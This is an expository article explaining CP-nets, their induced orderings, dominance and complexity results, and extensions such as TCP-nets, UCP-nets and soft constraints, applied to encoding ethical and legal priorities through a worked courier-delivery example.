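# Using CP-nets to represent subjective preferences together with ethical and legal priorities

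## What a CP-net is, and why ethical and legal priorities might fit in one

A conditional preference network, or CP-net, is a compact way to write down a ranking of options that have several parts. It consists of short conditional statements, such as "with meat, red wine is better than white, all else equal", and a graph showing which parts of the decision affect how others are ranked. Together, the statements and graph imply a ranking of complete options. Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues (2004) set out the standard definition in *CP-nets*. They wanted software that could help ordinary users choose, for instance among product configurations, without first asking them for numbers.

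Since about 2016, a small group of researchers has also used CP-nets to represent ethical and legal priorities. An ethical principle or a speed limit, for example, makes some options better than others regardless of what the person choosing would like. If these priorities can take the same form as the person's own preferences, one can measure how far apart the two rankings are and look for an option that ranks reasonably well in both.

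### Why a full ranking is too long to write down

A feature is one aspect of a decision that can take several values, and an outcome assigns one value to every feature. A decision with n yes/no features has 2ⁿ outcomes, which is 1,024 for ten features and 1,048,576 for twenty. Ranking 1,024 outcomes by asking a person which of two is better can take more than 8,000 questions. Hardly anyone would answer that many, and Boutilier and colleagues note that many users could not reliably compare such detailed alternatives.

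Most preferences have some structure. Boutilier and colleagues borrow an example from the philosopher Hansson, who told his wife that a round table was better than a square one for their living room. He meant that a round table was better than a square table of much the same height, wood, finish and price, not that any round table was better than any square one. Philosophers call this a preference *ceteris paribus*, or "all else equal". In a CP-net the phrase is strict, so the statement compares only outcomes that differ in the named feature and in nothing else. Logicians worked on such statements long before computer scientists did. The entry *Preferences* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2006) credits Halldén (1957) and von Wright (1963) with the first complete systems of preference logic.

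The saving comes from a property called preferential independence. Let X be one feature and Y all the others together. X is preferentially independent of Y if, for any two values x₁ and x₂ of X and any two settings y₁ and y₂ of the rest,

x₁y₁ ≽ x₂y₁ if and only if x₁y₂ ≽ x₂y₂,

where ≽ means "at least as good as". One answer about x₁ and x₂ then holds in every setting. With ten yes/no features that are all independent in this way, ten answers give a great deal of the ranking (though not all of it, as will appear).

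Full independence is rare, however. Most people's taste in wine, for example, depends on the food. A CP-net records a weaker property, conditional independence, which requires the equivalence above to hold only once the values of certain other features are fixed. Preferences over wine may well be independent of the dessert and the tablecloth once the main course is chosen.

### Statements, tables and the graph

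*Modelling Ethical Theories Compactly* (Loreggia, Rossi and Venable, 2017) illustrates the cp-statement, the basic unit of a CP-net, with the sentence "I prefer red wine to white wine if meat is served." This means that if two meals both contain meat and differ only in the wine, the one with red wine is better. The statement does not apply to meals with fish, or determine whether meat with red wine is better than fish with white.

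Francesca Rossi's slides *Moral Preferences* complete the example with a diner who prefers fish to meat, white wine with fish, red wine with meat, and peaches to strawberries. All the cp-statements for one feature make up its cp-table. The table for wine has two rows, one for fish and one for meat, while the tables for the main course and the fruit have one row each. The main course is a *parent* of the wine because its value affects the ranking of the wines. The dependency graph has an arrow from each parent to the features that depend on it. Here the only arrow goes from main course to wine, leaving the fruit unconnected.

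A CP-net is a directed graph over the features, with a cp-table for each feature that ranks its values for every combination of its parents' values. The net is acyclic if no path along the arrows leads back to where it started. A feature with k yes/no parents needs 2ᵏ rows, so the description stays short only if each feature has few parents.

### From tables to a ranking of outcomes

The tables rank values of single features. To rank whole outcomes one needs a way of linking them, and the link is the worsening flip: a change of one feature to a value that its cp-table ranks lower, with everything else left alone. Leaving the fruit aside, the dinner gives

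fish with white → fish with red → meat with red → meat with white.

Each arrow is one worsening flip. Changing white to red is a worsening because the main course is fish. Changing fish to meat is a worsening because fish is preferred and the wine stays the same. With meat, the lower row of the wine table applies, so changing red to white is also a worsening. One outcome dominates another if a chain of worsening flips leads from the first to the second, and the ranking that results from all such chains is the induced order. In this example, three cp-statements rank all four meals.

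In the middle of that chain, fish with red wine ranks above meat with red wine. The first meal violates a preference about wine and the second violates the preference about the main course, but the diner never said that the main course was more important than the wine. The fish ranks higher because the two meals differ only in the main course, so only the main-course table applies to them. Boutilier and colleagues call this effect somewhat surprising and say that, in general, preferences about parents have higher priority than preferences about the features that depend on them. Anyone who draws an arrow in a CP-net is therefore also claiming that the parent matters more, perhaps without intending to.

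They also prove that every acyclic CP-net is satisfiable, meaning that at least one complete ranking of the outcomes agrees with all its statements. To build such a ranking, they choose a feature with no parents and group the outcomes by its value, best value first. Within each group that feature no longer varies, so they remove it and repeat the procedure on the smaller net. For some cyclic nets, no complete ranking agrees with all the statements.

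A satisfiable CP-net need not give a complete ordering of outcomes. With fruit back in the example, a meal of fish, red wine and strawberries has a better main course than one of meat, red wine and peaches, but worse fruit. No chain of worsening flips leads from either meal to the other, so the two are incomparable.

"Incomparable" and "equally good" mean different things. If the two meals were equally good, changing the wine in the first from red to white, which is an improvement with fish, should make it strictly better than the second. But in the induced order, fish, white wine and strawberries is still incomparable with meat, red wine and peaches, because the ranking between fruit and main course is missing.

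A ranking can be missing for different reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates cases where reflection would fill the gap in exactly one way, cases where it could be filled in several ways, and cases where nothing can fill it, such as a choice between the death of two acquaintances and the death of one friend. Moral philosophers discuss the last kind as moral dilemmas. A CP-net represents all three in the same way, by the absence of a chain. The difference hardly matters for dinner, but for an ethical ranking it might matter a good deal whether the modeller forgot to ask or there was no answer to find.

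### A courier planning a delivery

A courier's plan for delivering one parcel has three features: Route (the school street or the ring road), Speed (50 or 30 km/h) and Parking (in the bus lane at the door or in a legal bay). Together they give eight possible outcomes. The courier's preferences form the *preference network*, and the ethical and legal considerations that apply to the delivery form the *priority network*. In the table below, ≻ means "is better than, all else equal".

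| Feature | Preference network | Priority network | Where the priority comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route | school street ≻ ring road | ring road ≻ school street | ethical |
| Speed | 50 ≻ 30 | on the school street: 30 ≻ 50 | legal |
| | | on the ring road: 50 ≻ 30 | not obstructing traffic |
| Parking | door ≻ bay | bay ≻ door | legal |

The preference network has no arrows because each of the courier's preferences holds whatever the other features are. One outcome dominates another when it is at least as good on every feature and better on at least one. The best outcome is the school street at 50 with parking at the door, and the worst is the ring road at 30 with parking in the bay. The eight outcomes form 28 pairs, of which the network ranks 19 and leaves 9 incomparable. For example, it cannot rank the school street at 30 against the ring road at 50 when parking is the same in both.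 The first has the better route and the second has the better speed, but the tables don't specify how to weigh route against speed.

The priority network has one arrow, from Route to Speed, because the better speed depends on the road. Its shape is the same as that of the dinner: Route plays the part of the main course, Speed that of the wine, and Parking that of the fruit. With parking held fixed, the worsening flips form a single chain:

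ring road at 50 → ring road at 30 → school street at 30 → school street at 50.

With parking added, the priority network ranks 22 of the 28 pairs of outcomes and leaves 6 incomparable. Its best outcome is the ring road at 50 with parking in the bay, and its worst is the school street at 50 with parking at the door, which is the courier's favourite. The only preference the two networks share is for 50 over 30 on the ring road.

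The priority network has two consequences that the table doesn't show. First, crawling along the ring road at 30 ranks above driving past the school at a lawful 30, because the arrow gives Route priority over Speed. That seems acceptable in this case. The second consequence is harder to accept. Suppose one courier takes the ring road at 50 and then stops in the bus lane, while another drives past the school at 50 and then parks legally. Most people would find the second plainly worse, but the network leaves the two incomparable, because Parking isn't connected to the other features and nothing weighs a parking offence against speeding near children. The network also doesn't record which statements are ethical and which are legal. The last column of the table is there for the reader and doesn't affect the ranking.

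### Priorities from outside the decision maker

Rossi and Mattei (2018), in *Building Ethically Bounded AI*, use the phrase "exogenous priorities" for rankings that constrain people's choices but are not their own subjective preferences. They name moral, ethical, religious and business values, and give everyday examples. A driver may want to get home as fast as possible, but laws and social norms limit the speed. A diner has preferences about food, but a doctor has recommended a diet.

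The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines a preference as a person's or group's subjective comparative evaluation, and contrasts it with the impersonal claim that one thing is better than another. Calling a speed limit a preference would therefore stretch the word. But the same entry observes that the logical properties of "better" do not seem to differ between the two uses. If A is better than B, then B is not better than A, whether the standard is someone's taste or the highway code. This is perhaps the simplest reason to expect that a formalism for preferences could also represent ethical and legal priorities. The similarity is only formal, however, and leaves open whether any particular body of ethics supplies a ranking at all, which philosophers dispute.

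The idea that a person needs more than one ranking goes back to the economist Amartya Sen. Economists had commonly given each person a single preference ordering, and expected it to reflect the person's interests, represent their welfare, summarise their view of what should be done and describe their actual choices. In *Rational Fools* (1977), Sen asked, "Can one preference ordering do all these things?" (the passage is reproduced in the 2006 blog post *Sen on Economic Rationality*). He thought that a person with no use for these distinctions "must be a bit of a fool". For example, someone who watched the courier's van turn into the school street would learn which route the courier chose, but not whether the courier thought it was the right one.

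Sen had already offered a positive proposal in an earlier essay, *Choice, Ordering and Morality* (1974). According to Loreggia and colleagues, he held that morality requires judgement among preferences themselves, and he introduced a *metaranking*, a ranking of rankings. The courier, for example, might have any of three preference orderings: the present one, one that favours the ring road but is otherwise the same, and one that matches the priority network throughout. A moral code in Sen's sense ranks these whole orderings rather than individual deliveries, presumably with the last on top and the present one at the bottom. Sen applied the idea to the prisoners' dilemma, in which two people who each act on their own ordering both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. A metaranking gives them a moral ground for preferring to act on an ordering other than their own.

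*Embedding Ethical Principles in Collective Decision Support Systems* (2016) connected this philosophy to CP-nets in the context of decisions that people and machines make together. Greene, Rossi and colleagues reasoned that ethical principles forbid some options outright, as constraints do, and that setting priorities among the principles calls for something like preferences. AI already had formal tools for both constraints and preferences, so they proposed adapting existing frameworks to ethical principles, moral values and safety constraints. The candidates included CP-nets and soft constraints, which attach a degree of satisfaction to each combination of values. Their example of a CP-net statement was a preference for driving slowly over driving fast on a country road, which has the same form as the speed rows in the courier's priority network.

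Greene and colleagues proposed a research programme and reported no working system or experiment. They left open the central question of whether, when a group decides by combining its members' preferences, ethical principles can be modelled as the preferences of one more "dummy agent" or need separate treatment. A dummy agent could be outvoted, so they wanted to replace ordinary preference aggregation with a procedure designed to stop preferences from overriding ethical principles. They also acknowledged that a rule such as "don't lie" is not specified in terms of a machine's actions, and that the machine must first recognise which acts would count as lying. In CP-net terms, somebody has to divide the situation into features like Route and Speed before any table can rank them.

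In her slides, Rossi put the case more directly. She described an ethical theory as a function from a context to a partial order over actions, partial because some actions may be incomparable, and remarked that this is not very different from what preferences define. As an example, she suggested merging a CP-net for the moral order with one for the preferences, giving priority to the moral one. Loreggia and colleagues then gave the argument that later work repeats. Ethical principles define "priority orderings over the possible decisions", which is the same kind of structure as a preference. Machines need compact descriptions of preferences over large sets of options, so it is reasonable to conjecture that they will need compact descriptions of ethical requirements too. This is a conjecture because an acyclic CP-net can represent only some orderings, and the argument does not guarantee that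 ethical orderings are among them.

Later papers extended the approach beyond general ethical principles. *Modeling Contrary-to-Duty with CP-nets* (2020) applied it to duties that arise once another duty has been broken, and *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?* (2022) applied it to people's judgements about breaking rules. The practical attraction of a shared formalism, according to Rossi and Mattei, is that it makes priorities of both kinds easier to compare and combine. They add that a system might reasonably use rules for its ethical limits and learned data for its goals, or the reverse, and that when they wrote, nobody knew how to compare the two in that case.

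Loreggia and colleagues also connected their work directly to Sen's. They suggested fixing one reference network, a "moral CP-net", and ranking every other CP-net by its distance from it. The courier's present preferences would then count as less moral than a set of preferences closer to the priority network. This makes Sen's idea something a computer could work with, but it also narrows the idea, because a ranking by distance from a single reference has one ideal set of preferences at the top. Sen's metaranking doesn't require a single ideal. A moral code could regard two quite different couriers as equally admirable, say one who keeps away from the school however much time it takes and one who takes the school street at a crawl to deliver medicine sooner, and no single moral CP-net would put both of them at the top.

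## Building a preference network and getting answers from it

To measure how far the courier's preferences lie from a moral reference, we first have to write the preferences down as a network and be able to get answers from it. Boutilier and colleagues describe how to do both, and show that some questions take far more computation to answer than others. Finding the best outcome takes a single pass through the features, but for some networks no known method can efficiently decide which of two given outcomes is better.

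### Choosing features and filling the tables

A modeller starts by listing the features and the values each can take. (Algorithms can also learn a network from a person's choices.) Because a cp-statement changes one feature and holds the others fixed, every feature must be able to vary on its own. Dimopoulos, Moraitis and Tsoukiàs, in *Qualitative Preference Modelling in Constraint Satisfaction*, separate the attributes that define the options from those that people only use to judge them. In a restaurant, three meals and three drinks define nine options, and cost may decide the choice between them without adding any more. For the courier, delivery time is an attribute of the second kind. It probably explains all three of the courier's preferences, but it depends on the route, the speed and the parking place, so it can't change while those stay fixed. Adding it as a fourth feature with two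 values would create 16 outcomes, of which at most 8 could happen.

Next, the modeller asks which other features could change the ranking of each feature's values. These become that feature's parents. Finally, the modeller fills each feature's cp-table by asking for a ranking of its values under every combination of its parents' values. The courier names no parents, so three questions about dependence and three about values complete the network.

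Leaving out a parent does more harm than including an unnecessary one. Suppose the courier first suggests that parking depends on the route, but then prefers parking at the door on both roads. The two rows of the parking table agree, so the arrow doesn't affect any flip, and the modeller can delete it and merge the rows. This is best done early, because unnecessary arrows lengthen the tables and can make the network look as if it has a cycle. When a parent is missing, an answer can be applied where the courier didn't intend it. If the courier answers "50" while thinking only of the ring road, the table applies that answer to the school street as well, and nothing in the finished network shows the mistake.

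Some people will leave rows blank or call two values equally good. A tie allows a flip in either direction without making the outcome worse, while a blank allows no flip. Most of the methods that follow can handle both, but there may be several best outcomes, and the fast test for ordering two outcomes is no longer guaranteed to work.

### Cycles and careless ties

Once the tables are complete, the modeller checks whether the arrows form a cycle. For example, a courier might prefer driving at 50 on the school street and at 30 on the ring road, but prefer the ring road when driving at 50 and the school street when driving at 30. Route and Speed are then each other's parents. Starting on the school street at 30, the courier would prefer to speed up to 50, then switch to the ring road, then slow to 30, then return to the school street. Each change is an improvement, so the tables imply that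 the school street at 30 is better than itself, and no ranking can satisfy them.

Reversing the preferences about the route, so that the courier prefers the school street at 50 and the ring road at 30, removes the contradiction without changing the graph. The school street at 50 and the ring road at 30 are each better than the other two combinations, and neither is better than the other. *The Computational Complexity of Dominance and Consistency in CP-Nets* (Goldsmith, Lang and colleagues, 2014) gives the same pattern for a diner who wants red wine with meat and white with fish, and also meat with red wine and fish with white. No acyclic CP-net produces this diner's ranking, because an acyclic network always has exactly one best outcome and the diner has two.

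The two groups disagree about how much this matters. Boutilier and colleagues found it difficult to think of natural cyclic networks, since a cycle implies that all the features in it are equally important, and they restrict most of their paper to acyclic ones. Goldsmith and colleagues reply that acyclic networks fail to capture human preferences even in some simple domains. They are probably right on this point, since their diner seems ordinary. Merging the main course and the wine into a single feature with four values removes the cycle, but it makes the table longer, and the diner has to rank meat with red wine against fish with white, or declare a tie.

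Ties need a separate check, even when the network has no cycle. Suppose a courier calls the two roads equally good, but prefers 50 on the ring road and 30 on the school street. Then the ring road at 50 is better than the ring road at 30, which is as good as the school street at 30, which is better than the school street at 50, which is as good as the ring road at 50. Again an outcome is better than itself, although each answer seems reasonable. The courier probably means only that the speed should suit the road, but expressing that takes a merged feature or a cycle. A tie between two values of a feature is safe if the tables of the feature's children are the same for both values.

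### Finding the best outcome

In an acyclic network, the best outcome can be found in one pass through the features, taking parents before children and giving each feature the value its table ranks highest, given the values already chosen. The time this takes grows in proportion to the number of features. The courier's features have no parents, so any order works, and the result is the school street, at 50, with parking at the door. In the priority network, Route has to come before Speed. The result is the ring road, 50 because the road is the ring road, and the legal bay.

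No other outcome is as good as the one this sweep produces. If the sweep starts from any other outcome, each step either leaves a feature unchanged or improves it, and the sweep always ends at the same outcome. Reversing the improving flips gives a chain of worsening flips from that final outcome back to the starting one, so the final outcome dominates every other.

The sweep also works when some features are already fixed. If the parcel is for a house on the school street, the route is fixed. The priority network then gives 30 and the legal bay, while the preference network gives 50 and the door. Rules that exclude combinations of values are harder to handle, and they matter when the two networks have to be reconciled.

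Boutilier and colleagues describe a viewer for medical records that uses the sweep in this way. The record has six components that the viewer can show, hide or present in other forms, giving 432 possible presentations. A physician's preferences over all of them fit in 13 table rows. By default, the viewer hides the CT scan. Because the scan is hidden, it shows a processed version of the recent X-ray, and because the X-ray is processed, it also shows the graph of muscle activity. When a reader zooms in on one corner of the scan, the viewer keeps that choice fixed and repeats the sweep. It then shows the unprocessed X-ray with a summary of the physician's notes beside it.

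Malizia (2018), in *More Complexity Results about Reasoning over (m)CP-nets*, shows that finding the value of even one feature of the best outcome is P-complete, so extra processors are unlikely to speed up the work much, because each choice may depend on earlier ones. He also gives a formula for an outcome's *rank*, the smallest number of improving flips that lead from it to the best outcome. In an acyclic network of two-valued features, the rank is the number of features on which the two outcomes differ.

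A lower rank does not always mean a better outcome. In the priority network, the worst outcome, the school street at 50 with parking at the door, differs from the best in two features. The school street at 30 with parking at the door is better, but differs from the best in all three.

### Comparing two outcomes

A *dominance query* asks whether one given outcome dominates another. Boutilier and colleagues prove that in an acyclic network a chain of worsening flips leads from A to B exactly when A is above B in every complete ranking that agrees with the tables. Searching for a chain therefore settles the question. For the courier's best and worst outcomes, one chain is

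school street, 50, door → ring road, 50, door → ring road, 50, bay → ring road, 30, bay.

The courier's features are independent, so these three changes can come in any order, which gives six such chains.

This also explains the count of 19 ranked pairs. The best outcome dominates the 7 others, and the 6 outcomes in between all dominate the worst. A value is a fault if the courier would rather have the alternative. Of the 6 outcomes in between, three have one fault and three have two. Each one-fault outcome dominates the two outcomes that have the same fault plus another, which adds 6 more pairs, so the total is 7 + 6 + 6 = 19.

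The other 9 pairs are incomparable. One such pair is the school street at 30 with the bay and the ring road at 50 with the door. From the school street outcome, the only worsening flip is to change the road, which leads to the worst outcome. From the ring road outcome, worsening flips can lower the speed or move the van to the bay, but none can change the road back to the school street, so neither outcome can be reached from the other. The school street outcome has two faults to the ring road outcome's one, but the definition of preference doesn't depend on the number of faults.

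Comparisons get more complicated when features depend on each other. Rossi's diner prefers fish to meat and matches the wine to the dish. Suppose the diner now ends the meal with either fruit or cheese, and prefers fruit after white wine and cheese after red. The network is now a chain from main course to wine to last course. Dimopoulos and colleagues work through a network of this shape and find only one incomparable pair. In the diner's case, the pair is fish with red wine and fruit, and meat with red wine and cheese.

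| Network | Arrows | Pairs ranked, out of 28 | Complete rankings that agree with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Courier's preferences | 0 | 19 | 48 |
| Courier's priorities | 1 | 22 | 14 |
| Dinner with a last course | 2 | 27 | 2 |

All three networks have eight outcomes, and the ones with more arrows rank more pairs, largely because each arrow gives the parent priority. So a person can build a network with few incomparable pairs without having thought about every comparison.

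The dinner also shows why a dominance query takes a search. Is fish with white wine and cheese better than meat with white wine and fruit? The two meals differ only in the main course and the last course. Changing the meat to fish is an improvement, but it leads to fish, white wine and fruit, which is the best meal of all, and no improving flip leads away from it. The sequence that works is longer:

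meat, white, fruit → meat, red, fruit → meat, red, cheese → fish, red, cheese → fish, white, cheese.

Each arrow here is an improving flip. The wine has to change to red to make cheese the better ending, and it changes back once the main course is fish. For a chain of five features, Boutilier and colleagues construct a query that takes at least nine flips, although the two outcomes differ in only three features. On longer chains of this kind, the number of flips grows with the square of the number of features.

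### How hard the search can get

If the graph is a tree and the features are two-valued, an algorithm from the same paper finds the sequence without having to undo a step. It starts from the supposedly worse outcome and sets aside any feature at the bottom of the tree that already has its target value. Among the remaining features, it finds one that can improve while nothing below it can, and flips it. It repeats these steps until no features are left, and the answer is yes, or until no such flip is available, and the answer is no. In the dinner example, the algorithm doesn't flip the main course first, because the wine below it can also improve.

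Other graphs are less kind. The table gives the cost of a dominance query for two-valued features, where n is the number of features.

| Shape of the graph | Cost of a dominance query |
|---|---|
| Tree (at most one parent per feature) | about n² steps |
| Polytree (no loop, even ignoring the direction of the arrows) | polynomial, if the number of parents has a fixed limit |
| At most one directed path between any two features | NP-complete |
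| Any acyclic graph | at least as hard as NP-complete problems; exact cost unknown |
| Any graph, including cyclic ones | PSPACE-complete |

*Polynomial* means that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the network. The bound can still be large. For a polytree of ten features with at most two parents each, it is about 160 million steps, up to a constant factor. For an *NP-complete* problem, a correct "yes" is quick to check once someone has found the evidence, but nobody knows a polynomial method that finds the evidence in every case. A *PSPACE-complete* problem takes only a moderate amount of memory, but most computer scientists believe it is harder than an NP-complete one. For trees, *The Complexity of Learning Acyclic Conditional Preference Networks* (2018) cites a linear-time method, which is better than the result in the table. Linear time is possible because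 a yes or no doesn't require writing out all the flips.

The proof of NP-hardness shows that the hard part is deciding which of several available improvements to make first. Boutilier and colleagues start from 3-SAT, a logical puzzle in which each of several variables must be made true or false so that every condition on a list holds. They turn each variable into two features, "true" and "false", which both start switched off and are better switched on. Each condition becomes a feature that can improve only while one of its variables has the right feature on and the opposite one off. Neither of a variable's features can be switched off again, so whichever is switched on first commits the search to a value for that variable. Finding an improving sequence therefore amounts to solving the puzzle.

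Their proof uses features with up to six parents. *Complexity Results for Preference Aggregation over (m)CP-nets* (2018) shows that three are enough, so the difficulty doesn't depend on large tables. In acyclic graphs with no limit on the number of parents, some queries may need exponentially long sequences of flips, so even a correct answer could be too long to check by following them. The 2018 paper still lists the exact complexity as an open problem, along with the complexity for features with more than two values.

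The PSPACE result covers networks with cycles. Goldsmith and colleagues prove it by translating planning problems into CP-nets. A planning action that changes one fact under certain conditions becomes a cp-statement that ranks the new value above the old one under the same conditions, so a plan becomes an improving sequence. Planning actions can change several facts at once, but a flip changes only one feature, so the proof breaks each action into single steps. A CP-net also needs a preference in every case, including those where no action is available, so the proof gives each feature a copy. The hardness remains even if the network is guaranteed to be free of contradictions.

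Checking a CP-net for contradictions is PSPACE-complete if its graph may contain cycles. It is still easy to tell whether a given outcome is undominated, by checking whether any single improving flip applies to it.

These are all worst cases, and many real queries are much easier. Boutilier and colleagues suggest first going through the features and discarding values that no improving sequence could use. For example, we can tell without any search that the school street at 30 with the bay does not dominate the ring road at 50 with the door, because an improving sequence would have to change the speed from 50 to 30, and no row of the courier's tables allows this. *Constrained Optimization with Qualitative Preferences* (2021) describes an algorithm for acyclic networks that splits a query into queries on smaller networks, and some queries end after a single check. For a network as small as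 the courier's, one can list all the flips.

### Ordering two outcomes without a preference

When a weaker answer is enough, an *ordering query* checks whether at least one complete ranking that agrees with the tables puts A above B, which is equivalent to B not dominating A. Boutilier and colleagues give a linear-time test for acyclic networks. The test looks for a feature on which A and B differ but whose ancestors (its parents, their parents and so on) all have the same values in A and B. If A has the better value on such a feature, B does not dominate A.

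The test can compare two of the courier's outcomes, the school street at 30 with the bay and the ring road at 50 with the door. No feature has ancestors, so the test can use all three. The school street outcome has the better route, so the ring road outcome does not dominate it. The ring road outcome has the better speed, so the school street outcome does not dominate it either. In this case, the test proves without a search that the two are incomparable.

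The test is less informative about the dinner. When it compares fish with red wine and fruit to meat with red wine and cheese, only the main course counts, because it is an ancestor of the last course. Fish is better than meat, so the test shows that the fish dinner may be ranked above the meat dinner, but it doesn't settle whether the opposite order is permissible. These two dinners are the only incomparable pair in that network, so the result doesn't mean that the diner prefers the fish dinner. The test can show that an order is permissible, but not that anyone has the corresponding preference, and an order that fails the test may still be permissible.

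This test is enough to sort m outcomes into an order that agrees with the network, in time proportional to nm². An online shop might reasonably display its products that way, since a customer will hardly mind which of two incomparable laptops comes first. But an ethical ranking would have to place the courier who speeds past the school above or below the one who stops in the bus lane, even though the priority network leaves them incomparable, and a reader might well mistake that order for a moral judgement.

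### What a CP-net cannot express

A CP-net can't represent every ranking. A CP-net with complete tables ranks every two outcomes that differ in just one feature, so it can't represent an ordering that leaves any such pair unranked. GCP-nets, a generalization that allows blank rows, remove this restriction and are useful for legal rules. An acyclic CP-net must also have a single best outcome, so it can't represent a code of conduct with two ideals and no ranking between them. Boutilier and colleagues left open the general question of which partial orders a CP-net can represent.

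Some complete rankings also agree with no acyclic network. Two features with two values each give four outcomes, and there are 24 ways to rank them without ties. Sixteen of these rankings agree with some acyclic network. The other eight put two outcomes that differ in both features at the top, such as the school street at 50 and the ring road at 30, and only a cyclic network agrees with them. With more features, according to Goldsmith and colleagues, the share of rankings that agree with an acyclic network becomes exponentially small. If cycles are allowed, every ranking agrees with some CP-net. Agreement is a weak requirement, though, because the network may not rank many pairs that the person does rank.

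A CP-net also doesn't record how strong a preference is. The courier may care a great deal about parking at the door and hardly at all about the route, but each preference is one row in a table, and both count the same.

CP-nets also give users no way to state directly that one feature matters more than another. The only substitute is the priority of parents over children, which is limited and which users do not choose. In the incomparable pair from the dinner example, the fish dinner has the wrong wine and last course, while the meat dinner has only the wrong main course. The main course has priority over the wine and over the last course separately, but the network does not determine whether it outweighs both together.

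Finally, some people want a preference to hold even when other things differ. Dimopoulos and colleagues give the example of someone who prefers going out to staying at home, whatever else happens and whoever comes along. A rule against speeding past a school might also be meant this way. In the courier's priority network, however, driving past the school at 30 and then stopping in the bus lane is incomparable with driving past at 50 and then parking legally, because the statement about speed applies only when the parking is the same.

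### Adding importance, wider comparisons or numbers

TCP-nets, or CP-nets with tradeoffs, let people say which features matter more. *Introducing Variable Importance Tradeoffs into CP-Nets* (2013) adds a second kind of arrow, which runs from a more important feature to a less important one. If Route is more important than Speed, then a better route is preferred whatever the speed, if everything else is equal. Importance can also depend on circumstances. In an example from Boutilier and colleagues, a traveller flying at night cares more about the seat than about the airline.

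For the courier, making Route more important than Speed ranks three more pairs, bringing the total from 19 to 22. Also making Speed more important than Parking brings it to 27. The only pair still unranked is again the school street at 30 with parking in the bay and the ring road at 50 with parking at the door, because one is better on Route, the most important feature, and the other is better on both Speed and Parking.

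In return, the decision maker has more questions to answer and the modeller has more to check, because importance arrows can contradict each other. *On Graphical Modeling of Preference and Importance* (2011) shows that a TCP-net is free of contradictions if its structure is acyclic in a suitable sense. The hardness results of Goldsmith and colleagues also apply to TCP-nets.

Nic Wilson introduced a more general language, conditional preference theories, which can rank the last pair. Each statement in these theories can name features that are free to vary. The courier could say that the school street is better than the ring road whatever the speed and parking, and the school street outcome would then be preferred. A lawmaker could say that 30 is better than 50 past the school, wherever the van parks afterwards. An ordinary cp-statement is the special case in which no other feature may vary.

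Such strong statements can easily contradict each other. If the school street is better whatever the parking, and the door is better whatever the route, then at any given speed the school street with the bay is both better and worse than the ring road with the door. A contradiction like this needs only two features, with no arrow between them. Goldsmith and colleagues show that dominance in Wilson's language is also PSPACE-complete.

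UCP-networks take the opposite approach and use numbers. *UCP-Networks* (Boutilier, Bacchus and Brafman, 2013) keeps the graph but replaces each ranking in a table with scores, so that an outcome's value is the sum of its features' scores. Suppose the school street is worth 5 points to the courier, driving at 50 is worth 3, the door is worth 4, and everything else is worth nothing. The school street at 30 with the bay then scores 5, and the ring road at 50 with the door scores 7. If the school street were worth 8 points, the order would be reversed. Any two outcomes can now be compared just by adding up their scores.

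The scores still have to be consistent with the tables. In the priority network, if driving at the right speed for the road is worth 1 point, the ring road must be worth more than 1. Otherwise the school street at 30 would score at least as much as the ring road at 30, which would contradict the table for Route.

The drawback is that someone has to supply the numbers, which CP-nets were meant to make unnecessary. *Compact Value-Function Representations for Qualitative Preferences* (2012) instead derives a numerical value function from statements of preference and importance, so people don't have to give any numbers. But a value function ranks or ties every pair of outcomes, so wherever people's statements leave two outcomes uncompared, the derivation adds a ranking or tie they never gave. This might be acceptable for a courier's tastes, but for ethical priorities it would mean letting an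 algorithm decide how many parking offences count as much as speeding past a school.

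## Writing ethical principles as a network

Some moral theories forbid actions, some add up their effects, and some only rank one action above another. Loreggia and colleagues reviewed the compact formalisms that AI researchers already used for constraints and preferences, and considered which kind of theory each could express. Their paper discusses possibilities and reports no experiments.

### Constraints, costs and rankings

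Deontological ethics, the tradition associated with Kant, sorts actions into permissible, impermissible and obligatory. Hard constraints, which exclude certain combinations of values, seem well suited to this. Loreggia and colleagues propose that an action is impermissible if it breaks any constraint, permissible if it is one of several that break none, and obligatory if it is the only one that breaks none. Without parking, the courier has four combinations of route and speed. If the courier's only rule is never to drive at 50 past the school, one combination is impermissible and the other three are permissible. If the courier also resolves never to use the school street and never to hold up traffic by driving at 30 on the ring road, only the ring road at 50 remains, so it is obligatory.

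Hard constraints make a prohibition absolute and are easy to check, but they don't distinguish among the actions they exclude. If the parcel is for a house on the school street, the courier's three rules forbid every option, and passing the school at 30 counts as just as wrong as passing it at 50. Loreggia and colleagues also concede that Kant's criteria are far from being a list of forbidden combinations. His best-known test is whether one could want everybody to act on the same principle, which the values of Route and Speed don't settle. The researchers suggest writing separate constraints for separate domains. In practice, a person would then do the Kantian reasoning in advance and give the machine only the conclusions.

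Soft constraints can be satisfied to different degrees, rather than only satisfied or violated. Each constraint gives an outcome a value, and these values are combined into the outcome's overall value. The general definition uses a structure ⟨A, +, ×, 0, 1⟩, where A is the set of values, × combines two values, + determines which of two is better, and 0 and 1 are the worst and best values. The modeller chooses which operations + and × stand for.

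| Type | Values | × (combine) | + (pick the better) | Worst | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | true or false | and | or | false | true |
| Weighted | costs from 0 to ∞ | add | take the smaller | ∞ | 0 |
| Fuzzy | 0 to 1 | take the smaller | take the larger | 0 | 1 |

This example applies all three versions to the courier, with invented numbers. The hard constraints forbid driving at 50 past the school and stopping in the bus lane. In the weighted version, driving has a penalty of 0, 1, 3 or 10 points, depending on the route and speed, and stopping in the bus lane adds 4. In the fuzzy version, the same four ways of driving have values of 1, 0.9, 0.7 and 0.1, and stopping in the bus lane has a value of 0.5.

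| Outcome | Hard | Weighted (cost) | Fuzzy (value) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ring road, 50, bay | permitted | 0 | 1 |
| ring road, 30, bay | permitted | 1 | 0.9 |
| school street, 30, bay | permitted | 3 | 0.7 |
| ring road, 50, door | forbidden | 4 | 0.5 |
| ring road, 30, door | forbidden | 5 | 0.5 |
| school street, 30, door | forbidden | 7 | 0.5 |
| school street, 50, bay | forbidden | 10 | 0.1 |
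| school street, 50, door | forbidden | 14 | 0.1 |
| Pairs told apart, out of 28 | 15 | 28 | 24 |

Weighted constraints are the natural choice for utilitarianism, since maximising a sum of benefits is much the same as minimising a sum of costs. They make any two options comparable, including speeding past the school and stopping in the bus lane. Someone must be willing to defend the comparisons that follow from the chosen costs. With these costs, three stops in the bus lane are worse than one drive past the school at 50. Costs also can't be negative, so a good deed can't cancel a harm. In soft constraints generally, combining two valuations never gives a result better than either, and Loreggia and colleagues leave open whether ethics should work that way.

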